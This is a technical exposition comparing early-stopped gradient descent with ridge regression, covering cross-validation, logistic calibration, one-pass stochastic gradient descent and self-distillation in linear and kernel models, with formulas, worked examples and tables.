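Leave-one-out cross-validation works well for choosing a ridge penalty. It normally requires refitting the model n times, once for each omitted example, but ridge regression needs only one fit to all the data, because the error on an omitted example equals its training error divided by 1 − h, where h measures how strongly the example's own label affects its prediction. Generalised cross-validation replaces each h with the average, the sum of the filter values divided by n. It works well for ridge regression even when p exceeds n.

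Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, prove that the generalised cross-validation estimate for early-stopped gradient descent fails to converge to the true prediction error at almost every stopping time, even when the inputs are independent and normal and the true relationship is linear. In their simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 inputs, the estimate was far off. In such overparameterised models, it grows without limit as training continues.

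The ridge shortcut fails for a stopped fit because the equivalent penalty q depends on the training inputs. In ridge regression, one can put the omitted example back, with the model's own prediction as its label, without changing the fit, because the restored example has zero error and the penalty stays the same. In a stopped fit, restoring the example changes q. In terms of individual training steps, the restored label equals the final prediction but not the earlier ones, so the example affects the weights throughout training. To avoid this, one would have to update its label at every step.

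Patil and colleagues prove that actual leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this problem, because its estimate converges to the true error along the whole path, even if the true relationship is nonlinear. In the limit, the stopping time with the lowest estimate therefore performs as well as the best one. They also give an exact formula that avoids the n separate training runs, but it requires an eigenvalue decomposition that takes too much computation for large datasets. A single held-out set, or five- or ten-fold cross-validation, can give biased estimates when p is comparable to n, because each fit uses noticeably fewer examples.

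### Beyond squared loss

With other losses, the eigen-directions no longer evolve separately and the filter formulas do not apply. A more general link to ridge comes from an inequality that Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, develop into a common framework. Let f be a convex training loss with bounded curvature, and let w be the weights after gradient descent from zero, with small enough steps whose sizes add up to t. Then for any other weights u,

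f(w) + ‖w − u‖²/(2t) ≤ f(u) + ‖u‖²/(2t).

The proof shows that each step of size η reduces the squared distance to u by at least 2η times the final difference f(w) − f(u). Summing over the steps cancels all the distances except the first and the last. The right side is a ridge-penalised loss with λ = 1/t when f is half the average squared error and the penalty is half of λ‖u‖².

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, use this inequality to compare the weights themselves. Let u be the ridge solution, which minimises the right side. The penalty makes the penalised loss curve upwards, so at w it exceeds its minimum by at least ‖w − u‖²/(2t):

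f(u) + ‖u‖²/(2t) + ‖w − u‖²/(2t) ≤ f(w) + ‖w‖²/(2t).

Adding the two inequalities cancels everything except

‖w − u‖² ≤ ‖w‖²/2.

The stopped weights are therefore between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the ridge weights, and the angle between the two vectors is at most 45 degrees. These limits hold at every stopping time, but they are loose, and two weight vectors 45 degrees apart can make quite different predictions.

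Paik and colleagues use the basic inequality to bound prediction error in linear, logistic and Poisson regression (a model for counts). If the inputs are well behaved and the comparison weights have length at most B, stopped gradient descent and ridge both have excess error of order at most B·√(p/n), up to logarithmic factors. Sharing an upper bound does not prove that the two methods have the same error, and for linear regression the true rate can be as low as p/n. But in their experiments with all three models, the two methods had similar errors and followed similar paths, with both few and many parameters.

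The penalty that early stopping resembles depends on the optimiser. Exponentiated gradient descent multiplies each weight by a positive factor at each step instead of adding to it, so the weights stay positive. By the same argument, stopping this method early acts like a penalty on the relative entropy between the weights and their starting values, instead of a penalty on squared length.

### Noisy labels in logistic regression

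Logistic regression with weight vector w predicts the probability that an input x belongs to the first of two classes as 1/(1 + exp(−x'w)). The loss for each example is the negative log of the probability the model gives the observed label. In an overparameterised model, some weight vector fits every observed label in the training set, including the wrong ones. Making such a vector longer always lowers the training loss, so the loss has no minimum. Gradient descent therefore lengthens w forever, while the direction of w converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin.

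A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. Suppose the true probability of the first class is 0.8 for some input and the model has the right weights. If training makes the weights ten times longer without changing their direction, the predicted class stays the same, but the predicted probability rises to 0.999999. One in five such inputs belongs to the second class, and the loss on each of these rises from 1.6 to 13.9. As the weights grow without limit, so does the expected loss on new data. Wu and colleagues prove this for any weights that grow forever in a fixed direction, and show that the error in the predicted probabilities does not vanish.

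Early stopping keeps the weights short. Suppose training stops when the training loss f first falls to f(u), its value at the true weights u. One step earlier, the loss was still at least f(u), so by the basic inequality the distance from the weights w to u was at most the length of u, and w was at most twice as long as u. Short weights with a low training loss also have a low loss on new data, and Wu and colleagues use a version of this argument to prove that stopped gradient descent is calibrated. Their result holds for every problem with normal inputs, labels that follow the logistic model and a signal of finite variance. The stopping time depends on the unknown true weights, so the theorem assumes ideal tuning and does not provide a practical stopping rule.

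Stopping also improves the predicted classes, which depend only on the direction of the weights. Wu and colleagues study problems where the signal lies in a few directions and the number of input directions grows like n·ln n, where n is the number of training examples. In these problems, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate that exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. By contrast, the excess error of stopped gradient descent falls as a negative power of n under mild conditions.

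Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, obtain a similar result for labels flipped at random. The inputs form two normal clusters, and each label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half. The logistic model is then incorrect because it allows probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, while the true probability of a label can't exceed 1 minus the flip rate. They stop gradient descent when the weight vector first becomes four times as long as the ideal one, which again requires knowing the ideal weights. If the input variances fall like i^(−2a), the excess error rate with n examples is of order n^(−2a/(2a+1)), and no classifier can guarantee a faster rate. If the number of inputs grows like n·log n, any linear classifier that fits all the labels has an excess error of at least order 1/log n. In their simulations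 with 972 examples, 3,888 inputs and 10% of labels flipped, the error fell during training and then rose as the classifier began to fit the wrong labels.

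## When early stopping and ridge give different results

Two recent theorems about early stopping and ridge regression seem to contradict each other. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a suitable stopping time has at most a constant times the error of ridge regression, and that its error can be smaller by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. Stark and Steinberger prove that stopped gradient descent cannot quite match the error of the best ridge fit, except in degenerate cases.

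Wu and colleagues' theorem covers signals of every shape, but it holds only up to constant factors, so two methods can count as equal even if one has twice the error of the other. Stark and Steinberger compare exact errors, but only on average over isotropic signals, for which tuned ridge is already the best estimator.

### Stopping removes bias faster in strong directions

When λ = 1/t, ridge regression leaves a share λ/(s + λ) of a coefficient unlearned, and early stopping leaves exp(−s/λ). For s = 1 and λ = 0.1, these shares are about 9% and 0.005%. Halving λ roughly halves the share for ridge regression but squares the share for early stopping.

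Ridge therefore needs a small penalty to remove the bias in a strong direction, which lets in more noise from the weak directions. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the noise variance is 1, and the whole signal lies in the first direction with b = 1. The table gives the lowest error each method can reach for predictions at the training inputs.

| Examples n | Best ridge | Best stopping | Ratio |
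|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.00080 | 0.00021 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000021 | 0.0000025 | 8.3 |

The squared bias of ridge is about λ² here. Roughly 1/√λ of the eigenvalues exceed λ, so the variance is of order 1/(n√λ). Their sum is smallest when λ is of order n^(−2/5), which gives an error of order n^(−4/5). With early stopping, t = ½·ln n is enough to reduce the squared bias to 1/n, and the variance is then of order √(ln n)/n. The error of early stopping falls almost as fast as 1/n, so the ratio of ridge's error to early stopping's error grows with n.

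### Which signals each method handles optimally

The size of this advantage depends on how much of the signal lies in the strong directions. Suppose that the population variances μᵢ fall like i^(−a), with a > 1. The source condition of order r requires that

Σ bᵢ²·μᵢ^(1−2r)

stay below a fixed bound. At r = 0, this only limits the variance of the signal, and at r = 1/2 it limits the length of β. Larger values of r force the coefficients in weak directions closer to zero. In kernel models, a larger r usually means a smoother function.

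No method can guarantee an error that falls faster than n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) for all signals that satisfy the condition. Wu and colleagues show that stopped gradient descent achieves this rate for every r ≥ 0, while ridge achieves it only for r between 0 and 1. For smoother signals (r > 1), ridge's rate stays at its r = 1 value, n^(−2a/(1+2a)), a limit that statisticians call saturation.

With a = 2 and r = 2, for example, the best possible error falls like n^(−8/9) and the ridge error like n^(−4/5). Even for the smoothest signals, the ridge error is larger than the best possible error by at most a factor of about n^(1/(1+2a)), ignoring constants and logarithms, which is about 16 for a = 2 and a million examples.

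Researchers had conjectured for decades that no choice of λ could avoid saturation. *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Li, Zhang and Lin, 2024) proved this for kernels that meet a mild continuity condition, provided the noise does not vanish and λ tends to zero as n grows. The lower bound holds for every non-zero function with r ≥ 1, so saturation is not limited to a few unfavourable cases.

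When the input dimension grows as a power of the sample size, ridge saturates above r = 1/2 instead of r = 1, under the conditions in *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* (2025). Stopped gradient flow still achieves the best possible rate there, up to a logarithmic factor. In an experiment with a very smooth target function in *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026), the largest error over all inputs was smaller for kernel gradient flow than for kernel ridge regression, and only ridge showed signs of saturation.

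### Why stopping is never much worse than ridge

The 1.69 bound already covers predictions at the training inputs, but Ali and colleagues could extend it to new inputs only for isotropic signals.

The proof by Wu and colleagues starts from the penalty q that a stopped fit implicitly applies in each direction. For gradient flow,

½·(s + 1/t) ≤ s + q ≤ s + 1/t.

The upper limit holds because q = s/(exp(ts) − 1) is at most 1/t. The lower limit holds because s + q = s/(1 − exp(−ts)) is at least as large as both s and 1/t, so it is at least their average, (s + 1/t)/2. Ridge divides by s + λ and the stopped fit divides by s + q, so when λ = 1/t the two divisors differ by at most a factor of two.

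Wu and colleagues adapt Tsigler and Bartlett's analysis of ridge, using similar inequalities for gradient descent. They obtain the same three-term upper bound on the excess risk, with 1/t in place of λ in the effective penalty. Since the excess risk of ridge also has a lower bound of this form, the excess risk of early stopping is at most a constant times that of ridge.

The upper bound fails when the effective number of fitted directions is too large a fraction of n. In that case, the ridge error is at least a constant times the noise variance. Stopping at t = 0 gives a fit that predicts zero everywhere, so its error is the variance of the signal. The theorem assumes that this variance is at most a fixed multiple of the noise variance, so the error from stopping at t = 0 is at most a constant times the ridge error.

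The other assumptions are that the true relationship is linear and that the inputs, after rescaling, have independent, light-tailed coordinates. The main version also averages over signals whose coefficients along the eigenvectors of the population covariance are uncorrelated, for instance because each has a random sign. These coefficients can be of any size, so the signal need not be isotropic.

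The theorem settles the question Ali and colleagues left open, except for the constant, which may be larger than 1.69. It covers only penalties λ ≥ 0 and step sizes small enough that no coefficient overshoots. Wu and colleagues conjecture that early stopping can also match ridge regression with negative penalties if gradient descent takes larger steps.

### Why ridge still wins for an isotropic signal

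Stark and Steinberger allow any training inputs and any covariance for the new ones, but they assume an isotropic signal. The average squared coefficient is then v/λ* in every direction, where λ* is the best ridge penalty. Completing the square in the general risk formula gives the average error of a filter g in one direction with s > 0:

v/(s + λ*) + (v/λ*)·((s + λ*)/s)·(g − s/(s + λ*))².

The first term is the error of the best ridge fit. The second is the extra error from using any other filter, and it is zero only if g = s/(s + λ*). The total error on new inputs is a weighted sum of these expressions with non-negative weights, because the terms that mix directions average to zero. A method therefore matches the best ridge fit only if its filter equals the ridge filter in every direction that affects the predictions.

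After k steps of size η, the part of a coefficient that gradient descent has not learned is (1 − ηs)^k. To match ridge, this has to equal λ*/(s + λ*), which for steps that do not overshoot requires

η = (1 − (λ*/(s + λ*))^(1/k))/s.

The right side takes different values for different s, so a single step size can't satisfy the equation for two distinct positive eigenvalues. The exceptions are the degenerate cases where the inputs are all zero or their positive eigenvalues are all equal.

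Stark and Steinberger state the result for every step size, but it can fail when steps overshoot. For example, with λ* = 1 and eigenvalues 1 and 4.83, two steps of size 0.293 reproduce the best ridge fit exactly, because both methods have filter values of 0.5 and 0.83. This only happens when the eigenvalues are related in a particular way, so it hardly affects the practical conclusion.

In their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 independent normal inputs, averaged over 1,000 runs, the error of plain gradient descent fell and then rose, and its lowest point was still higher than the error of tuned ridge. (They report a penalty of 1, but their formula gives 4 for their noise variance of 4 and signal strength of 2.) The difference can be tiny, as in the similar simulation by Ali and colleagues.

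An average over isotropic signals can hide large differences in favor of either method. Stark and Steinberger note that their results no longer hold if β points along the leading eigenvector of the sample, as in the first table above. Ridge does clearly worse there, but signals that lie mostly in weaker directions offset this in the average.

Early stopping is therefore the better choice if the signal probably lies in the strong directions, and its advantage grows with the sample size. If there is no reason to expect the signal in one direction more than another, ridge is slightly better.

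### Using a penalty and early stopping together

Gradient descent can also minimise a loss that already contains a ridge penalty λ. With gradient flow, the filter at time t is then

s/(s + λ)·(1 − exp(−t(s + λ))).

During training with ridge penalty λ, the filter rises from zero towards the ridge filter for λ. If the signal is isotropic and λ ≥ λ*, the filter never passes the ideal value s/(s + λ*), so every step reduces the average error. Variance still grows during training, but the squared bias falls faster. If λ < λ*, the filter eventually passes the ideal value in every direction, and stopping early helps.

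Stark and Steinberger prove the steady fall in error for gradient descent with constant steps of at most 1/(s₁ + λ), where s₁ is the largest eigenvalue. At λ = λ*, the error approaches that of the best ridge fit, so training can continue for as long as computing resources allow. Each step takes on the order of np operations, while an exact ridge solution takes on the order of np·min(n, p). Penalised gradient descent therefore takes less computation if it needs fewer than min(n, p) steps.

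One still has to find λ*. Estimating it from the training data with their method takes about as much computation as one exact ridge fit, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation takes about that much for each candidate penalty. They prove that, for large n and p, gradient descent with the estimated penalty has almost the same error at every step as gradient descent with the true λ*.

Sonthalia and colleagues extended the result to step sizes that change during training. They tested it with 40 examples and 100 inputs, with the variance of the jth input falling as 1/j². The best ridge penalty was about 0.31. With penalties of 0 and 0.06, the error reached a minimum and then rose, but with 0.31 and 0.49 it fell throughout training.

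The same pattern appeared with 1,000 handwritten digits and with 1,000 small colour photographs, using artificial labels made from an isotropic signal plus noise. At half the best penalty, stopping early still helped, though less than without a penalty. At one and a half times the best penalty, it did not help for any of six step-size schedules. Without a penalty, stopping early was also unnecessary when the step sizes shrank exponentially.

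The ideal stopping time in a direction with eigenvalue s follows from setting the combined filter equal to s/(s + λ*):

t = ln((s + λ*)/(λ* − λ))/(s + λ).

It goes to infinity as λ approaches λ*. Sonthalia and colleagues get a single stopping time from this by setting s to the mean of the positive eigenvalues. On the image data, this estimate was close to the best stopping time for most schedules. For the rest, the error at the estimated time was similar to the error at the best time.

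They also suggest that combining a small penalty with early stopping may outperform the best ridge fit. For an isotropic signal, which their theorem also assumes, the completed square shows that the combination can't do better on average. In their simulation, the two methods had about the same error.

### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

The batch gradient descent considered so far uses all the examples at every step. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after each example, and its one-pass form uses each example only once. Wu and colleagues study a version in which the step size halves at regular intervals.

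In strong directions, one-pass descent reduces bias exponentially, as early stopping does, so it doesn't saturate on smooth signals. But training ends when the data run out, and the steps must stay small to keep it stable, so directions with variance well below about (ln n)/n remain mostly unlearned. This increases the error when much of the signal lies in those directions, which happens when r is small.

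The worst-case error falls as n^(−x), up to logarithmic factors. The table gives x when the input variances fall as 1/i² (a = 2).

| Source condition r | Ridge | Stopped batch descent | One-pass descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

One-pass descent achieves the best possible rate only when r ≥ (a − 1)/(2a), which is 1/4 here because a = 2. For every r, early-stopped batch descent achieves the best possible rate, and so does at least one of ridge and one-pass descent.

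That optimality applies to the hardest signals in each class. Wu and colleagues construct an individual problem on which batch descent does worse than one-pass descent. The whole signal lies in a single direction with variance n^(−0.9) and coefficient n^0.45, so the signal's variance is 1. Almost all the other variance is spread evenly over at least n² − 1 other directions.

Together, these weak directions act like a ridge penalty of about 1/n, which leaves a fraction of about n^(−0.1) of the important coefficient unlearned, however long training runs. Batch descent therefore has an error at least of order n^(−0.2), even without label noise, while one-pass descent has an error at most of order (ln n)/n.

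The difference comes from reusing examples, which lets batch descent partly fit each label through the weak inputs and leaves less error to drive the important coefficient. In one-pass descent, the changes one example makes to the weak inputs' weights barely affect the prediction for the next example, so nearly the full error continues to drive the important coefficient.

These rates only take effect in extremely large samples. A rough calculation for a million examples gives an error of 0.04 for batch descent and 0.75 for one-pass descent. One-pass descent becomes more accurate only at around 10³⁰ examples. The construction shows that batch descent can be worse than one-pass descent by more than any constant factor, but it gives no practical reason to prefer a single pass.

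Wu and colleagues also give a condition under which batch descent is at most a constant factor worse than one-pass descent, whatever the signal. For any threshold, the total variance of the directions whose variance is below it must be at most a constant times the threshold times the number of directions above it. Variances that fall exponentially or like i^(−a) with a > 1 satisfy this condition. It essentially excludes the long, flat tails that make benign overfitting possible.

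Training usually makes several passes over the data. If each pass uses every example once, stopping after the first pass gives one-pass descent, and making many passes with very small steps approximates gradient flow. Tuning both the number of passes and the step size therefore makes such training at least as good as either method, up to constant factors. Wu and colleagues leave open whether it can do better than both.

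## What one round of self-distillation does to a linear model

The only new labels a self-distilled student gets are its teacher's predictions, so it has no information that the teacher lacked. If the teacher is an unpenalised least-squares fit, the student reproduces it. But with a ridge penalty, the student shrinks predictions that the teacher has already shrunk, and this second shrinkage can lower the error.

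### The student's filter

Let ŷ be the teacher's predictions at the training inputs. The student minimises

(1 − ξ)·‖y − Xw‖²/n + ξ·‖ŷ − Xw‖²/n + λ·‖w‖²,

with the same penalty λ as the teacher. Expanding the squares turns this, up to a constant, into the ordinary ridge objective with the mixed labels (1 − ξ)y + ξŷ. The weights 1 − ξ and ξ add up to 1, so the objective stays convex even if one of them is negative.

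Take one eigen-direction with eigenvalue s and least-squares coefficient ŵ. The teacher's coefficient is rŵ, where r = s/(s + λ). Least squares on the mixed labels would give (1 − ξ)ŵ + ξrŵ, and the student's ridge penalty multiplies this by r again. The student's filter is therefore

g = (1 − ξ)r + ξr².

At ξ = 0 this is the teacher's filter, and at ξ = 1 (pure distillation) it is r². Under pure distillation, a direction with r = 0.9 is scaled by 0.81, and one with r = 0.2 by 0.04.

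Setting r² equal to s/(s + q) gives the ridge penalty q that would produce the same shrinkage in that direction:

q = 2λ + λ²/s.

Pure distillation acts like a penalty of about 2λ in strong directions and a much larger one in weak directions, but the equivalent penalty for early stopping never exceeds 1/t.

### A straight-line step along the ridge path

As λ varies, the ridge solution traces a curve, the ridge path. The derivative of r with respect to λ is −s/(s + λ)², and r − r² equals λs/(s + λ)². The student's filter can therefore be written as

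g = r − ξ(r − r²) = r + ξλ·(dr/dλ).

Since ξ and λ are the same in every direction, this also holds for the whole weight vector:

student = teacher + ξλ·(derivative of the ridge solution in λ).

Dang and colleagues prove this identity for predictions at any input and extend it to kernel ridge regression and to penalties that weight some directions more than others.

One round of self-distillation thus moves the weights from the teacher along the tangent to the ridge path, in the direction of a larger penalty if ξ is positive and a smaller one if ξ is negative. For small ξ, the student is close to a ridge fit with penalty (1 + ξ)λ.

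Larger steps move the fit off the ridge path. Where s = λ, for example, pure distillation gives a filter of 0.25, while ridge with penalty 2λ gives 0.33. Rinaldo (2026) points out in *Optimal Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* that one can't in general get the student from the teacher just by changing λ. This allows distillation to do better than every ridge fit.

### Bias, variance and the best mixing weight

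Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, derive the student's bias and variance for fixed training inputs. In one direction with true coefficient b, they are

- squared bias: b²·(1 − r)²·(1 + ξr)²
- variance: (v/s)·r²·(1 − ξ(1 − r))²

Both follow from putting the student's filter into the general risk formula. As ξ rises from 0 to 1, the bias increases and the variance decreases in every direction with s > 0. The factor multiplying the bias grows most where r is close to 1, where the teacher's bias is small. The factor multiplying the variance falls most in the weak directions, where r is close to 0.

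Summed over directions, the error is a quadratic in ξ. Its minimum is at

ξ* = [Σ s(v − λb²)/(s + λ)³] / [λ·Σ s(v + sb²)/(s + λ)⁴].

The ideal penalty for a single direction is v/b². Directions whose ideal penalty is above λ add positive terms to the numerator, which favours more shrinkage, and directions whose ideal penalty is below λ add negative terms.

The table applies the formula to the earlier example, with eigenvalues 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, b = 0.5 and v = 0.01. The best ridge penalty is 0.04.

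| Teacher's λ | Teacher's error | Pure distillation | Best ξ | Error at best ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1.193 | 0.663 | 1.34 | 0.627 |
| 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.535 | 1.03 | 0.535 |
| 0.04 | 0.525 | 0.578 | 0 | 0.525 |
| 0.16 | 0.594 | 0.704 | −1.50 | 0.532 |

Pure distillation helps the two teachers that shrink too little and harms the other two. With the best ξ, a penalty four times too small or too large does little harm. But no student in the table does better than tuned ridge, because the coefficients are equally large in every direction, which makes tuned ridge the best filter.

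### Weights above one and below zero

Practitioners usually keep ξ between 0 and 1, so that the student's labels lie between the original labels and the teacher's predictions. Das and Sanghavi show that when the labels are very noisy, the best ξ can be larger than 1, which makes the weight on the original labels negative.

Suppose an example has the label 5 and the teacher predicts 4. At ξ = 1.5, the student's label is 3.5, which is below even the teacher's prediction. At ξ = −0.5, it is 5.5, which is farther from the prediction than the original label was. Das and Sanghavi call the first case anti-learning, and Dang and colleagues call the second pro-learning.

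Anti-learning makes sense if most of the gap between the label and the teacher's prediction is noise. The teacher fitted part of the label's noise, so its prediction is still too close to the label, and moving further from the label removes more of the noise.

With the inputs, λ and the true coefficients held fixed, the best weight ξ* has the form (Av − B)/(Cv + E), where A, B, C and E are positive, so it always rises with the noise level v. If the labels were pure noise, the best filter would be zero. The student reaches zero in a given direction when ξ = 1/(1 − r) = 1 + s/λ, which is more than 1. The best single ξ is a weighted average of these values across directions, so it also exceeds 1. Without noise, the ideal filter is 1, which requires ξ = −1/r, and the best single ξ is below −1.

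### A guaranteed gain over the teacher

Das and Sanghavi assume a linear relationship and measure the error in the coefficients. Dang and colleagues need neither assumption. Let R(λ) be the teacher's expected squared prediction error on new data, given the training set, and let D be the average squared difference between the predictions of the teacher and those of the purely distilled student. The student's predictions lie on a straight line in ξ, so its error is exactly

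R(λ) + ξλ·R′(λ) + ξ²·D.

If R′(λ) is not zero, a small enough step in the right direction lowers the error. The best step and its error are

ξ* = −λR′(λ)/(2D) and R(λ) − λ²R′(λ)²/(4D).

The optimally mixed student thus has lower error than its teacher at every λ where the teacher's error curve is not flat. The sign of ξ* is opposite to the slope's, so ξ* is positive when a larger penalty would reduce the teacher's error. These results hold for any data with finite second moments, even if new inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs.

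However, changing λ would also improve the teacher wherever the error curve is not flat. Dang and colleagues reply that the best λ can be hard to find, because the cross-validation error may have more than one local minimum. This is a weak argument for ordinary ridge regression, since after a single eigenvalue decomposition, the fit for each λ takes little extra computation. Distillation saves more time when each fit requires a lot of computation, because it needs only one extra fit.

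One step also can't fully repair every teacher. Dang and colleagues give formulas for the student's error when the teacher's penalty goes to zero or infinity, for uncorrelated inputs with unit variance and an isotropic signal. The table gives the resulting excess risk in units of the noise variance, for a signal with twice the variance of the noise.

| Inputs per example p/n | Best ridge | Teacher, λ → 0 | Its best student | Teacher, λ → ∞ | Its best student |
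|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.217 | 0.250 | 0.217 | 2.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 9.00 | 4.32 | 2.00 | 1.15 |

At p/n = 0.2, the student of an unpenalised teacher is nearly as good as the best ridge fit. At p/n = 0.9, near the double-descent peak, distillation about halves the excess risk, but it is still more than four times that of the best ridge fit. Starting from a teacher with far too much shrinkage works better at this ratio.

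### Finding the weight without refitting

For any weight ξ, the student's prediction is the teacher's prediction plus ξ times the difference between the purely distilled student's prediction and the teacher's. The best ξ can therefore be found by a least-squares regression of the teacher's errors on that difference, using held-out data. Since ξ is the only unknown, there is no need to train a student for each candidate value. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, derived this formula for kernel ridge regression and also allowed weights outside the range from 0 to 1.

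Dang and colleagues use generalised cross-validation instead of held-out data. They divide the teacher's training errors by 1 − Σr/n, as usual, and those of the purely distilled student by 1 − Σr²/n. They then compute the weight ξ from the corrected errors. Their theorem states that, as n and p grow in proportion, the estimates of ξ and of the student's error converge to the correct values.

For the weight, this seems to need a further correction. Leaving out an example changes the purely distilled student twice: the student loses an example, and its teacher's predictions for all the other examples change. Working through the leave-one-out formulas for both fits gives the same estimated error but multiplies the weight by

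(1 − Σr/n)/(1 − Σr²/n).

With p = n uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, pure-noise labels and λ = 1, the uncorrected weight is about 2.13, while the best weight is 1.67. The correction makes little difference when there are many more examples than inputs, and it never changes the sign of the weight.

The derivative formula applies only when the student uses the same inputs as the teacher. The teacher could instead label new inputs for the student to train on. For uncorrelated inputs with equal variance and an isotropic signal, Dang and colleagues prove that an equal number of new inputs gives no better result than reusing the old ones, if the two models' predictions are mixed optimally in both cases. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) finds that optimally mixing the teacher with a student trained on new inputs still improves on the teacher alone for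 almost every pair of penalties. But more unlabelled inputs do not always help, and the best weight can't be determined from the new inputs and the teacher's outputs alone.

### Does distillation help when the penalty is well tuned?

The teacher's error curve is flat at the best ridge penalty, so ξ* = 0 and distillation with the same λ does not reduce the error. Dang and colleagues therefore present their method as a low-compute way to improve poorly tuned teachers. But the best student may have a different λ, so the fair comparison is between the best ridge fit and the student with the best combination of λ and ξ.

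For an isotropic signal, no combination can beat tuned ridge on average. Das and Sanghavi also prove that distillation gives no improvement at any noise level for some individual problems, such as one with equally large coefficients in every direction, as in the first table.

They also give a condition under which distillation does win. At the best ridge penalty λ, add up

s_j·s_k·(s_j − s_k)·(b_j² − b_k²)/[(s_j + λ)⁴(s_k + λ)⁴]

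over all pairs of directions j and k with positive eigenvalues. If the sum is positive, the best ridge penalty is a local maximum of the optimal student's error, so some other λ gives a better student. The sum is positive if the coefficients are larger in directions with larger eigenvalues.

As a function of λ, the ridge filter s/(s + λ) is convex, so its tangent lies below it. A student that starts from a slightly different penalty and moves along the tangent to the best one therefore shrinks a little more than the ridge fit at the best penalty. This extra shrinkage is proportional to s/(s + λ)³, whereas the shrinkage from a small increase in λ is proportional to s/(s + λ)², so the extra shrinkage affects weak directions (those with small s) relatively more. By also adjusting the length of the step, the student can shrink weak directions more and strong ones less than any single λ allows,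 which helps if the signal lies mostly in the strong directions.

This example keeps the four eigenvalues and v = 0.01 but puts the whole signal in the strongest direction, with b = 0.5. The best ridge fit has λ ≈ 0.26 and an error of 0.026. The best student has λ ≈ 0.09, ξ ≈ 1.3 and an error of 0.019. Gradient flow stopped at the best time has an error of 0.015, so distillation here recovers much of early stopping's advantage over ridge.

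Das and Sanghavi show that only the leading directions need their coefficients in the right order, provided the remaining eigenvalues are small enough and the noise is large enough. They simulated 100 directions, with the signal split equally between the two strongest, and the best student had a lower error than the best ridge fit at all three noise levels they tried.

Dang and colleagues give a more general test that works for any squared prediction error. Near the best penalty λ*, the slope R′(λ) is about R″(λ*)·(λ − λ*). Inserting this into the formula for the optimal student's error shows that the error falls as λ moves away from λ* if

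D < ½·λ*²·R″(λ*).

When the signal is isotropic and error is measured in the coefficients, the two sides are equal on average. The student's error then changes very little around λ*, which is why the penalty made so little difference in the first table.

### What happened on real data

Dang and colleagues compared the two methods on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Inputs | Best student beats best ridge? |
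|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlogFeedback | Number of comments on a blog post in the next 24 hours | 2,619 | 280 | Yes |
| Air Quality | Nitrogen dioxide level from sensor readings | 5,175 | 8 | Yes |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate of a community | 398 | 99 | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Class of a small image, from features of a pretrained ResNet-18 network | 2,000 | 512 | No |

On all four, the optimally mixed student had a lower test error than its teacher at every penalty where the teacher's error curve was not flat. But the best weights for these curves came from the test data, so the formula above guarantees that the student does at least as well as its teacher on those data. The more informative result is that the estimates computed from the training data alone closely followed the student's test error, particularly on the image data, where the training and test sets were most alike.

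The objection that distillation adds nothing to a well-tuned penalty was therefore correct for two of the four datasets. The curvature test predicted the outcome for all four, but passing it is not necessary for distillation to help. Rinaldo reports that with a different split of the air-quality data, the test was not passed but the best student still beat the best ridge fit.

The air-quality records are in time order, so the test data came from a later period than the training data. The best weights for this dataset were also extreme, and Rinaldo plots them on a scale up to 1,600. Weights can be this extreme because the step is proportional to ξλ. With λ = 0.0001, a step equivalent to raising the penalty by 0.1 requires ξ = 1,000. A search restricted to weights between 0 and 1 would miss most of the gain on this dataset.

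### Repeating the process with a fixed weight

If each student becomes the next teacher and λ stays the same, pure distillation gives the filter r^k after k fits. After five fits, a strong direction with r = 0.9 keeps about 59% of its coefficient, while a weak one with r = 0.5 keeps about 3%.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, prove a version of this for kernel models. They choose a new penalty in each round so that the average squared training error on that round's labels equals a fixed tolerance. Since the labels shrink from round to round, the penalty has to grow. The fitted function is a weighted sum of basis functions, one per eigen-direction, and the weights of the weaker ones shrink fastest, so fewer basis functions contribute noticeably after each round. Once the average squared label falls below the tolerance,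 the zero function meets the tolerance and the model collapses to it.

The paper's example used 11 evenly spaced points on a sine curve with added noise, and a penalty that favoured smooth functions. The first rounds of distillation reduced overfitting, but later ones made the curve too flat, and after four fits the solution collapsed. A few rounds can therefore help when the teacher shrinks too little, but many rounds cause underfitting.

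Mobahi and colleagues also argue that early stopping can't concentrate the fit on a few basis functions in this way. By early stopping they mean a larger error tolerance, which amounts to a larger ridge penalty, but the argument also covers gradient flow. For both ridge regression and gradient flow, g(s)/s falls as s increases, so the ratio of the larger to the smaller of two directions' filters can't exceed the ratio of their eigenvalues. After k rounds of fitting with pure distillation, the filter ratio can be up to the kth power of the eigenvalue ratio.

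Keeping some weight on the original labels prevents the collapse. Borup and Andersen study students that mix the original labels with the previous student's predictions, using the same ξ < 1 in every round. Each new filter is then

g_new = r·(1 − ξ + ξ·g_old).

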